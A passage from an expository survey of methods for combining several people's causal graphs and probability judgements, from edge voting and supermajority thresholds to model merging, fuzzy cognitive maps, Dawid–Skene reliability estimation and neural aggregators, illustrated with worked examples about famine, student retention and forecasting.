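Disagreement is also harmless if it runs along one dimension. In another version of the famine example, all three experts think that poor crops cause famine and disagree only about conflict. One thinks that conflict causes famine directly, another thinks that it does so only by damaging the crops, and the third believes in both effects. If the experts are lined up with the third in the middle, then for every edge, those who draw it and those who don't are on opposite sides of the line. No majority can form without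 the middle expert, so the majority graph is that expert's graph.

This guarantees coherence, but the agency can't know whether its experts line up until it has seen their graphs. If they do, the vote produces a graph as accurate as the middle expert's, and that expert may be less accurate than the typical one.

### Requiring a supermajority

The agency can also drop neutrality and make an edge harder to accept than to reject. With m factors, the longest possible cycle has m edges, and someone whose graph has no cycles can draw at most m − 1 of them. So n people can cast at most n × (m − 1) votes for that cycle's edges. If each edge needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the people, the full cycle needs more than n × (m − 1) votes, so it can't be accepted. A lower threshold is enough to block shorter cycles.

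The threshold is therefore above 75% for four factors, above 90% for ten and above 95% for twenty. No lower threshold is safe for every group, because if m people each leave out a different edge of an m-edge cycle, exactly (m − 1)/m of them support each edge. When there are no more people than factors, the rule requires unanimity, so Dina, Emil and Farah would keep only the edge from rainfall to crop yields.

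Here, whether an edge is kept depends on the number of factors, which has nothing to do with whether the edge is true. The two edges that 80 of the 100 teachers drew pass the threshold for four factors. If the school added six more factors to its list, both edges would be dropped, even though no teacher had changed their mind about them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, prove a version of the threshold result for weighted votes and apply it to graphs that computer programs learn from data. They note that a lower threshold is enough when long cycles are impossible. In simulations with 100 factors, where one factor caused all the others, raising the threshold from 50% to 99% increased the share of missed edges only from 0.8% to 2.3%. But their method gave nearly all the weight to three programs that each missed fewer than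 3% of the edges. With people who disagree as much as the famine experts, raising the threshold would remove far more edges.

A less demanding option is to take an ordinary vote and repair any cycles afterwards. Wu and colleagues remove the least supported edges, wherever they are in the graph, until no cycle remains. *CauTion* (2026) describes a method that queries a language model about the doubtful edges in a cycle and removes the least supported ones only as a last resort. Counting votes would not help with Dina, Emil and Farah, because every edge in their cycle has two votes. Removing one of those edges at random would break the cycle, but if Dina is right, there is a two in three chance that the deleted edge is a true one.

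### Deciding edges together

Other rules abandon independence, so the decision on one edge can depend on the others. The agency could consider the edges in sequence and skip any that would complete a cycle. If it starts with crop yields to famine and then considers famine to conflict, both win, so it must reject the edge from conflict to crop yields, and the result is Dina's graph. If it starts with famine to conflict and then considers conflict to crop yields, it gets Emil's graph. A third order gives Farah's, so whoever sets the order can decide which of the three graphs is chosen.

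Experts can also manipulate the result by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the order favours Dina, but Emil cares most about persuading the agency that conflict damages crops. If he hides his belief that famine leads to conflict, that edge has only Dina's vote and fails, so the edge he cares about can be accepted. List reports that a rule is immune to this kind of manipulation only if it satisfies independence and never counts extra support for an edge against that edge. Anyone who abandons independence therefore has to trust the contributors to be sincere, or make sure they have nothing to gain from misreporting.

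A more even-handed rule chooses the cycle-free graph that differs from the individual graphs on the fewest edges in total. In the famine example, Dina's, Emil's and Farah's own graphs tie for the lowest total. Each differs from the other two on two edges apiece, for a total of four, so the agency would need another way to break the tie. The chosen graph is a compromise between opinions, so it will contain any error that most of them share.

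The last option is to accept a dictator. Bradley and colleagues think this may sometimes be reasonable, if the agency trusts one expert to draw the graph and then consults everyone about the probabilities. The graph will be coherent, but it will leave out anything about the structure that only the other experts know.

### A path that everyone believes in

Voting can also lose information without producing a cycle. Bradley and colleagues describe a group that agrees that one factor affects another but disagrees about the steps in between. Suppose three experts all think drought causes famine. One thinks it does so by ruining crops, another by killing livestock, and another by drying up the rivers that carry food to market. Each edge gets one vote out of three, so the majority graph has no edges, and drought has no effect on famine in it.

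The rules that decide edges in sequence or look for the nearest graph don't help. The empty graph differs from each expert's graph by two edges, for a total of six, whereas any one expert's graph differs from the other two by a total of eight. All three experts may be right, since drought could cause famine in all three ways.

Averaging the weights preserves the path but weakens it. If each expert gives both edges on their route a weight of +0.9, each predicts that drought raises famine by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After averaging, every edge has a weight of 0.3, and the three routes add up to 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27, a third of what each expert predicted. Bradley and colleagues offer no specific remedy, but they take the case as a reason to look beyond individual edges.

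### What averaging does to agreed independence

If we average the experts' probabilities and infer the causal structure from the result, instead of using their graphs, we can lose independence relations on which all the experts agree. Suppose two experts think drought and conflict both contribute to famine but do not influence each other and have no common cause. Each expert treats drought and conflict as independent, so for each expert the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities.

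| | Drought | Conflict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Pessimist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

If drought and conflict were still independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the averaged figures it is 0.34, so the chance of conflict is 68% during a drought and 32% otherwise. Neither expert believes the two are connected. The connection appears because a drought is a sign that the pessimist is right, and the pessimist also expects conflict.

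In general, if the experts give probabilities a₁ and a₂ for drought and b₁ and b₂ for conflict, the gap is

(a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂) / 4,

which here is 0.6 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.09. It vanishes only if the experts agree on at least one of the two probabilities. Unequal weights don't solve the problem unless one expert gets all the weight, and Genest and Wagner showed in 1984 that many other ways of combining probabilities, including geometric averages, have it too.

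Genest and Wagner concluded that we shouldn't require a combined forecast to preserve independence. That seems right for someone who only needs a forecast and doesn't know which expert to trust, because a drought should make them more worried about conflict. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the independence follows from causal beliefs the experts share. An agency that read the averaged figures as a causal model might expect the end of a drought to reduce conflict, which both experts would deny.

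### Graph first, probabilities second

Bradley and colleagues therefore propose two stages. The experts first settle on a graph by one of the routes above. Then, for each factor, they combine their probabilities for it given its direct causes, and multiply the results as in any Bayesian network. In the drought example, the graph has no arrow between drought and conflict. The agency averages the experts' probabilities to get 0.5 for each, then multiplies these to get 0.25 for both together, as independence requires.

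Suppose the agreed graph runs from rainfall to crop yields, from crop yields to conflict, and from both crop yields and conflict to famine. If each factor has two possible values, each expert must supply nine probabilities: one for rainfall, two each for crop yields and conflict, and four for famine. Without the graph, each would need to supply 15, including awkward ones such as the chance of high rainfall, poor crops, little conflict and famine together. The agency can also give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict, whereas ordinary averaging of the joint probabilities requires each expert to have the same weight on every factor.

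The method has trouble with experts who disagree with the agreed graph. Someone who thinks that famine causes conflict, and that crop yields don't cause it directly, still has to say how likely conflict is when crops are poor. She could report how often she expects the two to occur together, estimate how likely conflict would be if somebody deliberately ruined the crops, or answer as if she accepted the agreed graph. These three answers can differ, and Bradley and colleagues leave open which one the agency should ask for.

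A strict voting threshold in the first stage also affects the second. When an edge fails to pass, some factors must be treated as independent in the combined probabilities, even if most experts think they are connected. The combined probabilities can then be coherent but less accurate than the plain average. If drought does provoke conflict and the true probability of both occurring is 0.35, the average of 0.34 is much closer than the 0.25 that results from assuming independence.

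In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) use the same two stages to combine models when the result must also be counterfactually fair. Because of the theorem, they too find no single correct rule for the first stage.

### Merging models that fit together

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) imagine a policymaker who wants to choose an intervention. They merge two experts' causal models only if the models are compatible, rather than counting votes. Each model has an equation for each factor, which fixes the factor's value for every combination of its causes' values.

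In one of their examples, an expert thinks that domestic violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and that the call affects whether the police make an arrest. Another expert draws an arrow straight from violence to arrest, then traces how an arrest affects later violence through formal and informal sanctions. The direct arrow leaves out the call but doesn't contradict the longer route.

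Two models are compatible if, for every factor they share, one model is at least as detailed as the other about that factor and otherwise agrees with it. Roughly, the more detailed model may add steps between the factor and its causes in the simpler model, but both models must give the factor the same value whenever the other factors they share have the same values. The merged model takes each factor's equation from whichever model is more detailed about that factor. In the example, the merged model includes both the call to the police and the effects of the sanctions.

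Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no cycles and keeps every conclusion that followed from either expert's model. The policymaker can also use it to examine combinations that neither expert could have assessed alone, such as a change in arrest policy together with a change in sanctions. These guarantees concern only coherence, so if one expert is wrong about the effects of an arrest, the merged model will contain the same mistake.

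The test is strict. Suppose one expert thinks that conflict causes famine only by damaging crops, and another thinks that it causes famine directly and does not affect crops. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so the two are incompatible. Experts who use the same list of factors have no extra steps to add, so their models are compatible only if they are identical. The method would therefore not help Ada and Ben. It is useful when experts list different factors because they know about different things.

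Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except neutrality, which they consider unreasonable. But the method does not merge the difficult cases, so in practice it also gives up much of universal domain.

They offer two ways to get a partial result from models that fail the test. In their example, two models of radicalisation in American prisons both include disorder as a cause but differ on what causes disorder. In one, the causes are corruption, lax management and freedom of movement. In the other, they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, deprivation, and the use of inmates to keep order. Under a weaker test, the merged model includes all six causes but leaves the result undefined for combinations that neither expert considered. Alternatively, the policymaker can split the models into parts and merge only the parts that agree. Splitting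 also suits the inquiry into the 2007 death of Peter Connelly, a child known as Baby P, because each expert dealt with a single area, such as the police or social services.

### Choosing an intervention when models conflict

If some models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give each possible merged model a probability. Suppose the aid agency has three models and a confidence in each. In the "crops" model (confidence 0.4), conflict causes famine only by damaging crops. In the "direct" model (confidence 0.6), conflict causes famine directly. The "corruption" model (confidence 0.5) extends the direct model by adding that government corruption fuels the conflict. The direct and corruption models are compatible, and merging them gives the corruption model. The crops model is incompatible with both.

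The agency calculates the probability that exactly these experts are right and the others wrong, treating the experts' mistakes as independent. It then excludes the impossible combinations and the case where everyone is wrong, and divides by the total probability of the remaining combinations, which is 0.56.

| Correct models | Probability before dividing | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
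| Direct only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Corruption only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Direct and corruption | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The probability that an intervention works is the total weight of the models in which it works. If fighting corruption would prevent famine only in models that include corruption, its chance of success is about 54%. If protecting food supplies from conflict would work in every model where conflict directly affects famine, its chance is about 86%. The agency can then compare these figures with the costs.

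This avoids forcing contradictory beliefs into one graph, but the resulting weights depend on the agency's confidence in each expert and on the assumption that the experts' mistakes are independent. Suppose five experts offer the same model, a sixth offers an incompatible one, and the agency has 0.6 confidence in each expert. The method gives the shared model a weight of 98%. If the five learned it from the same textbook, their agreement justifies a much lower weight. The next section describes statistical methods designed to improve on this by using contributors' answers to learn how much weight to give each of them.

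### Experts who have studied different things

A missing arrow, like a zero in the Baltic cod maps, can mean either "no effect" or "no opinion". Alrajeh and colleagues treat both as a claim that there is no direct effect. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) record which possible causes each expert considered for each factor, so they can merge some models that would otherwise appear to conflict.

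In their example, a scientist asks two specialists about a chemical reaction. One specialist studies the reaction itself and knows that it needs a total of 9 units of the two reactants in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot conditions. The other studies how one of the reactants forms and knows that freezing temperatures add 2 units of it. She hasn't considered whether temperature affects the reaction, and thinks it always needs 5 units. We would expect the same rule from someone who had only watched the reaction in cool conditions.

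Friedenberg and Halpern say that one model "can explain" another's account of a factor under two conditions. Its expert must have considered at least the same possible causes, and for every result in the other model, some setting of the remaining factors must produce the same result. Here the reaction specialist's model can explain the other model's account of the reaction, and the reactant specialist's model can explain the other's account of how the reactant forms. The merged model takes each part from the specialist who studied it more thoroughly. With 3 units of each reactant before the effect of freezing, the total is 8. The reactant specialist would expect a reaction, but the merged model correctly applies the threshold of 9 and predicts none.

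However, if one model can reproduce another's results only by assuming a different background condition for each result, the match may be a coincidence. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest giving less weight to merged models that need many such assumptions. They leave the size of the penalty to the decision-maker, and the experts' models don't show what size is right. In one of the paper's examples, a merged model has a weight of 47% without a penalty. Dividing by the number of background settings it needs reduces this to 28%, and an exponential penalty reduces it much further.

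Merging by focus area can also create a cycle even when the experts don't disagree. Suppose one expert has found that A affects B and C affects D, and another has found that B affects C and D affects A. Neither has considered the other's links, but the combined links form a cycle. Friedenberg and Halpern's quick safeguard is to overlay the two graphs and look for cycles. The merged model is coherent if there are none. A cycle may mean that the experts have discovered a real feedback loop, which a cycle-free model can't represent.

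### Allowing cycles

Bradley and colleagues regard giving up acyclicity as a major departure from the usual understanding of causation. Fuzzy cognitive maps give it up by allowing cycles. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, point out that averaging any number of these maps always produces another fuzzy cognitive map, as does averaging ordinary cycle-free graphs. The theorem doesn't apply because no average is ruled out for containing a cycle.

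In return, the user of a fuzzy cognitive map gives up probabilities of events. A simulation with feedback may settle into one state, repeat a sequence of states or, with complicated update rules, never settle into a pattern. In Osoba and Kosko's small map of dolphins and sharks, a shark appears, the dolphins flee, tire and rest, and their rest attracts a shark again. That cycle is easy to interpret, but a long cycle or chaotic behavior may not be. Reasoning from an effect back to its cause is also difficult, because the user may have to try many starting points to find those that lead to the observed result.

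Averaging can also cancel out opposing beliefs. If half the experts think food aid reduces conflict and half think it increases conflict equally strongly, the average weight is 0, just as if nobody saw a connection. Osoba and Kosko describe a way to preserve both beliefs by pairing every factor with its opposite, such as stability with instability, but this doubles the number of factors.

The averaged map can also make a prediction that every contributor rejects. Suppose we restate the famine factors as drought, crop failure, famine and conflict, and give every arrow that Dina, Emil and Farah drew a weight of +1. Under the simple weighted-sum rule, a drought held at 1 produces a crop failure of 1 in all three experts' maps. In the averaged map, each edge of the cycle has a weight of 2/3, and the feedback raises crop failure to about 1.42. Famine settles at 0.95, while the average of the experts'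 predictions is 0.67.

The averaged map may be more accurate than any of the experts' maps if famine, conflict and crop failure make one another worse, but if Dina is right, the extra 0.42 is an artefact of combining them. The map is acceptable as a fuzzy cognitive map either way, so you can't tell from its form which is true. A larger panel may not help either. Osoba and Kosko note that as a random sample of experts grows, the averaged map approaches the average for all experts, which still contains any bias they share.

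## Statistical and neural methods for combining causal judgements

A plain average gives everyone the same weight on every edge, including people who know nothing about it. Suppose the school asks five people how strongly each of six things directly affects retention. Gita is an educational psychologist, Hugo is a private tutor, and Iris, Jonas and Kemi are classroom teachers. In the table, a 0 means the person considered the edge and rejected it. Only the first three things listed actually affect retention.

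| Possible cause | Gita | Hugo | Iris | Jonas | Kemi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Self-testing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Sleep | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Highlighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Neat notes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Re-reading | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

### Means, medians and ordered averages

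The mean works fairly well here because every true edge has a higher mean than every false one. A cut-off of 0.2 therefore gives the right graph, but the school couldn't know to choose it over 0.3, which leaves sleep out of the graph.

The three classroom teachers also dominate the mean because there are more of them. To prevent this, the school could average the weights within each profession and then take the median of the three averages. For sleep, the group means are 0.5, 0.7 and 0, so the median is 0.5, about twice the plain mean. A fisheries study described later combined its maps this way. The result depends heavily on who decides the groups. If the school groups Gita with Hugo because both work with one pupil at a time, and separates Iris (primary) from Jonas and Kemi (secondary), the group means are 0.6, 0 and 0, and the median is 0.

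Ordered weighted averaging sorts the answers for each edge from largest to smallest and gives a fixed weight to each position in the list:

combined weight = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ,

where b₁ is the largest answer, b₂ the next largest, and so on, and the v's add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the first position gives the maximum, putting it all on the last gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, sleep gets (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.43. A measure called orness shows where a set of weights lies between the minimum (0) and the maximum (1):

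orness = [(n − 1)v₁ + (n − 2)v₂ + … + vₙ₋₁] / (n − 1).

Here it is 0.75. The rule favours any edge that somebody strongly believes in, which keeps sleep but also doubles the weight of highlighting, from 0.10 to 0.20. The weights belong to positions, not people, so the rule can't favour Gita over Kemi.

*Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps* (Papageorgiou, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used a version that learns the position weights to combine 179 maps by more than 600 participants in an anti-poverty programme in India. For each edge, the procedure sets a target between the smallest and largest answers, closer to the largest the more optimistic the decision-maker is, and fits the position weights to these targets. With an optimism of 0.75, the target for sleep would be 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.525. The learned weights therefore reflect a chosen degree of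 optimism, and the calculation uses no information about what actually reduces poverty.

Papageorgiou and colleagues also multiplied each weight by the participant's stated confidence. A strong effect (0.8) held with medium confidence (0.6) becomes 0.48, almost the same as an effect of 0.5 held with complete confidence (1.0). We can't tell from the product whether someone firmly believes in a moderate effect or suspects a strong one. The participants' maps started from edges that 31 programme officials had drawn. Participants could add edges but none did, so no method of averaging their weights could have restored a cause that the officials overlooked.

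### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on medical records, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. It alternates between scoring the observers against the current best guess at the answers and revising that guess, giving more weight to observers with higher scores.

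We can apply it to the table by treating any weight above 0 as "yes, this edge exists". The majority says yes to spacing and self-testing and no to everything else. If we provisionally take the majority's answers as correct, Gita, Hugo and Iris are each right on five of the six edges, and Jonas and Kemi are each right on four. The odds that one of their answers is right are therefore 5 to 1 for Gita, Hugo and Iris, and 2 to 1 for Jonas and Kemi.

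Next, the method revises the answers. If each person j has accuracy aⱼ and people err independently, the odds that an edge exists are

prior odds × Π (over those who said yes) aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) × Π (over those who said no) (1 − aⱼ)/aⱼ.

For sleep, starting from even odds, the two people who said yes contribute 5 × 5 = 25, and the three who said no contribute 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. The probability that sleep matters is therefore 25/45, or 56%, although most of the panel rejected it. The school then scores everyone again against the revised answers, weighting each answer by its probability. Gita's and Hugo's accuracies rise to 91%, Iris's falls to 74%, and Jonas's and Kemi's fall to 57%. With these accuracies, the probability for sleep rises to 96%. The school repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing.

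This simplified version gives each person a single accuracy. The full model gives each person two error rates, because someone can be good at spotting real edges but poor at rejecting false ones. *Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea to causal graphs, where an expert can also get an arrow backwards. Its model gives each expert three probabilities: reporting a real edge in the right direction, reporting it reversed, and correctly reporting that there is no edge.

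Suppose these are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 for one expert. When no edge exists, the expert invents one 20% of the time, equally often in each direction. Suppose also that before asking anyone, we expect an edge from A to B with probability 10%, the reverse with probability 10%, and no edge with probability 80%. If the expert reports an edge from A to B, the three possibilities have relative weights of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The reported edge has a probability of only 40%, because most pairs of factors have no edge, which makes false reports common. If a second, independent expert with the same accuracy agrees, the probability rises to 80%.

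Amirkhani and colleagues add this evidence to a score for how well each candidate graph fits observed data, so the graph doesn't depend on the opinions alone. When the accuracy estimates are too uncertain, a second version of their method averages over all the accuracies an expert might have. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that an expert's answer about one pair gives no information about the other pairs, which they admit isn't true in general. In simulations, a plain majority vote without data did badly, mainly because the experts had left many pairs unanswered.

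People also find some questions harder than others. Item response models, which come from educational testing, express this by setting the chance of a right answer to

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

In a simple item response model, someone with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time about an edge of difficulty −1 and half the time about an edge of difficulty 1. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to people's labels for images, music and text without using the correct answers. On five of six datasets, its estimates of ability closely matched those made with the correct answers. The models also gave the best labels on four datasets, though by small margins.

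### When agreement is mistaken for skill

Gita and Hugo's scores rose because they agreed on all six edges. Their scores would have been the same if Hugo had copied Gita's answers. In the example he didn't copy them, and sleep does matter, but no one could learn either fact from the table of answers.

Even when nobody copies, the recorded answers alone don't determine the truth. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (Shaham, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) lists what Dawid and Skene's model needs to recover the true answers to a large number of yes/no questions. There must be at least three contributors, none of them guessing at random, and their errors must be independent. Even then, two solutions fit equally well, because reversing every inferred true answer and replacing each accuracy a with 1 − a leaves the probability of the recorded answers unchanged. Choosing between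 them requires assuming that people are right more often than wrong, and so siding with the majority.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, explicitly relies on agreement. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes it as estimating each person's "competence" from how far they agree with the others, then averaging the answers weighted by competence. This is reasonable for a question such as which foods a community considers festive, where the consensus is the truth, but it is riskier for questions about causes.

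Weighting people by agreement can make a shared bias worse, as the example of the 100 teachers shows. The plain average of their weights for the effect of the quiz score on retention was +0.50, and the true weight is +0.1. Suppose the school weights each teacher by one over their squared distance from the average model. The squared distances are 0.06 for an Ada, 0.38 for a Ben and 0.87 for a Cora, so the 70 Adas get 95% of the total weight. The new average is +0.67, which is further from the truth. For the direct effect of spacing, the average falls from +0.32 to +0.22, when it should be +0.6. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their method could likewise give low ability scores to people who hold valid minority views.

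McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, try to detect when the majority is wrong by also asking each person to predict how the others will answer. Suppose 80% of teachers would say that a high quiz score leads to retention if it did, and 70% would say so even if it didn't, since they see good scores every day. In fact it doesn't, so 70% say yes. Teachers who know these rates but began with no view on which case holds will expect about 75% to say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than they predicted, so the simplest form of the method correctly chooses it.

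The method does well on questions from art prices to skin lesions, but it needs contributors who know how their colleagues would answer in either case. It also needs a large crowd, because with 100 teachers, chance alone typically moves the share of yes answers by 4 or 5 points, about as much as the gap in this example.

### Questions about edges and questions about order

The methods so far take a completed table as given. Lin and colleagues provide a broader framework that also covers what to ask. An edge question has three possible answers: A directly affects B, B directly affects A, or neither. If G is the true graph, yᵢ is the answer to question qᵢ, and Θ stands for the person's knowledge and habits, then

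P(G, Θ | answers) ∝ Π P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Θ) × P(Θ | G) × P(G).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The terms on the right are the probability of the answers given what the person is like, the probability of such a person given the graph, and the initial probability of the graph.

The order questions mentioned earlier use a scale from −10 to 10 and cover indirect effects as well as direct ones. Someone may rate smoking as strongly upstream of breathlessness while denying that there is a direct edge, because smoking acts through lung disease. The formula gains a list Φ, which gives every factor a score for how far upstream it is:

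P(G, Φ, Θ | answers) ∝ Π P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Φ, Θ) × P(Φ | G, Θ) × P(Θ | G) × P(G).

Because the scores place the factors along a single line, the result can't contain a cycle. But the scores don't settle real disagreements. For example, if Dina, Emil and Farah answer only about crop yields, famine and conflict, with equal strength, all three factors get the same score.

Order questions suit people who are unsure, and they also make errors easier to detect, since a person who puts A above B, B above C and C above A has contradicted themselves. But they would not have helped the school with the question of spacing, because everyone would place spacing upstream of retention whether or not they thought it worked through the quiz score.

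Lin and colleagues rate respondents on four qualities: how much of the graph they know, how accurate their beliefs are, how confident they are, and whether they answer in good faith. They distinguish five types of respondent, though a real person is usually a mixture.

| Type | Knowledge and behaviour | Effect on a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows the whole graph without error (an ideal for comparison) | Pulls every edge towards the truth |
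| Perfect but incomplete | Right wherever they answer, silent elsewhere | Weakens true edges if silence counts as 0 |
| Imperfect | Knows a good deal but reverses or invents some edges | Adds false edges |
| Uncertain | Mostly right but hesitant | Weakens true edges through low ratings |
| Bad actor | Misleads on purpose | Can distort any edge |

The types describe people one at a time, so they don't distinguish 70 imperfect teachers who each make a different mistake from 70 who all make the same one. For widely held false beliefs, Lin and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistent answers, repeating questions, asking what would happen under an intervention, and checking against outside sources such as language models. But Ada's answers are consistent, so only an outside source could expose her mistake, and a language model may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. Panels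 of language models can't safely replace a trusted reference either. In two tests in *JuryProbe* (2026), models on panels without references missed the same false statements about 3 and 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Finished graphs or single answers

The school can build a complete model for each person and then merge the models, or it can estimate the shared graph directly from all the answers. Lin and colleagues call these expert-level and query-level aggregation. If Θₘ is the finished model for person m out of M people, the expert-level version is

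P(G, Θ | Θ₁, …, Θ_M) ∝ Π P(Θₘ | G, Θ) × P(G, Θ).

Combining individual models needs less computing, and anyone can inspect each model. But this method has to turn each person's answers into one model first, which can hide their doubts. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid some of this loss by letting an expert submit several models. If the agency thinks an expert has a 60% chance of being right, and the expert is split 70 to 30 between two graphs, the agency treats that expert as two experts with 42% and 18% chances of being right.

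In the query-level version, the chance that person m gives a certain answer about factors u and v can depend on a product of two terms:

fₘ(u, v) × g(u, v).

The term g represents how hard the pair is for everybody, and fₘ adjusts this for the person. A lung specialist who answers only four questions can then strongly influence those four and no others, without anyone having to make up the rest of the specialist's graph.

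Estimating fₘ is difficult. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, so 100 people give 19,000 combinations of person and pair, each with at most one answer unless the school repeats its questions. A single answer can't show how reliable someone is on that pair. Fitting the model requires assuming that reliability carries over between similar pairs, for example that a person who is right about smoking and cancer is probably right about smoking and bronchitis.

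### What a neural network adds

A neural network can combine the judgements, but using one doesn't by itself make the method more powerful. Shaham and colleagues proved that Dawid and Skene's model for yes/no questions is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine with one hidden unit, a small network that adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability. In the sleep example, each answer from Gita, Hugo or Iris has a weight of ln 5 = 1.61, and each from Jonas or Kemi has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69. A yes adds its weight and a no subtracts it. The total is 1.61 + 1.61 − 1.61 − 0.69 − 0.69, or about 0.22, which gives the same 56% as before.

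Extra layers can help when people's errors are related. If several teachers trained at the same college, one unit in a lower layer can come to represent their common opinion, and the top unit can count that opinion once instead of several times. In some of Shaham and colleagues' tests, strongly related answers became almost independent by the last hidden layer. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) handles groups of related contributors with a simpler statistical model. Hossain and colleagues discount agreement between language-model judges whose errors are correlated. When one group is especially prone to error, they rank examples by the support from judges outside that group.

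All of these methods need a lot of answers. Shaham and colleagues' simulations had 15 contributors and 10,000 questions, whereas a graph of 20 factors has only 190 pairs to ask about.

A network can make up for some of this shortage by using the meaning of the questions. Its input is a description of the pair, such as "sleep, retention", converted into a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. The network estimates the probability that the edge exists, and a separate component for each person converts this into a prediction of that person's answer. Suppose the estimated probability of an edge from sleep to retention is 70%, and the estimated accuracy is 90% for Gita and 60% for Jonas. The predicted probability of a yes is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% for Gita and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% for Jonas. Training adjusts the edge estimates and the personal components together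 to match the recorded answers as closely as possible. If a personal component also depends on the description, it can capture differences in reliability between topics, such as when someone is reliable about lungs but not about travel.

Without personal components, the network learns only what people in general say. The best single prediction of the 100 teachers' weights for the quiz score and retention is their mean, +0.50, if training minimises the squared error, or their median, +0.7, which is also Ada's weight, if it minimises the absolute error.

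In principle, a network that reads whole graphs could also learn how edges depend on one another. For instance, it could learn that people who draw a chain from A through B to C often add a needless arrow from A to C. It would need many elicited graphs paired with the true graphs to tell needless arrows from real ones.

The gains on ordinary labelling tasks have been modest. Wullschleger and colleagues compared several networks that learn from individual people's labels with a network trained on majority votes. Some were more accurate, but none was significantly better in both accuracy and calibration. In a well-calibrated network, labels given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The most accurate method, AnnotMix, appeared poorly calibrated. Poor calibration would matter in a causal model, because a system that acts on the model needs an accurate measure of how doubtful each edge is.

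### Several consensuses at once

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) combines cultural consensus theory with neural networks. A network pretrained on text or images supplies a list of numbers φₖ for each item k, and each group v of people has its own weights ω_v. The group's consensus on the item is φₖ multiplied by ω_v. A person's answer differs from their group's consensus by a random error, whose typical size is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The model also corrects for people who favour one end of the scale or avoid its extremes. It estimates from the answers how many groups there are and who belongs to each.

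They tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, including the riskiness of technologies, the healthiness of foods and the funniness of jokes. For items it had not seen, the model explained an average of 33% of the variation in ratings when it assumed a single consensus and 41% when it allowed several. A single consensus was not the best fit for any of the 40 sets.

Applied to causal models, the method could separate the Adas from the Bens instead of averaging them to +0.50, which nobody believes. It could also predict how each group would answer a question the school hadn't asked. But it would not show which group was right. Gürkan and Suchow left out topics with fully objective answers because they aimed to describe what groups believe.

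### Training on what actually happened

The methods above that learn from answers alone cannot distinguish a world in which the Adas are right from one in which they all make the same mistake. Both worlds can produce exactly the same table, so more training on it does not help. Distinguishing them requires extra information, such as predictions about other people's answers, data on the factors themselves, or known outcomes. Later experiments show that models can sometimes outperform the people they imitate, but this depends on how those people's errors are distributed.

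When outcomes are known, a network can learn whose answers to trust and even whose to reverse. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probabilities of events, trained two combiners on 160 events with known results, and tested them on 94 later events. The score was the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

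| Combiner | Error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both trained combiners beat the mean, the median and every individual model, but the network did no better than the weighted sum. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The weighted sum did barely better than that, and the network did slightly worse. The events were hard for every model to forecast, and the combiners had only 160 examples to learn from.

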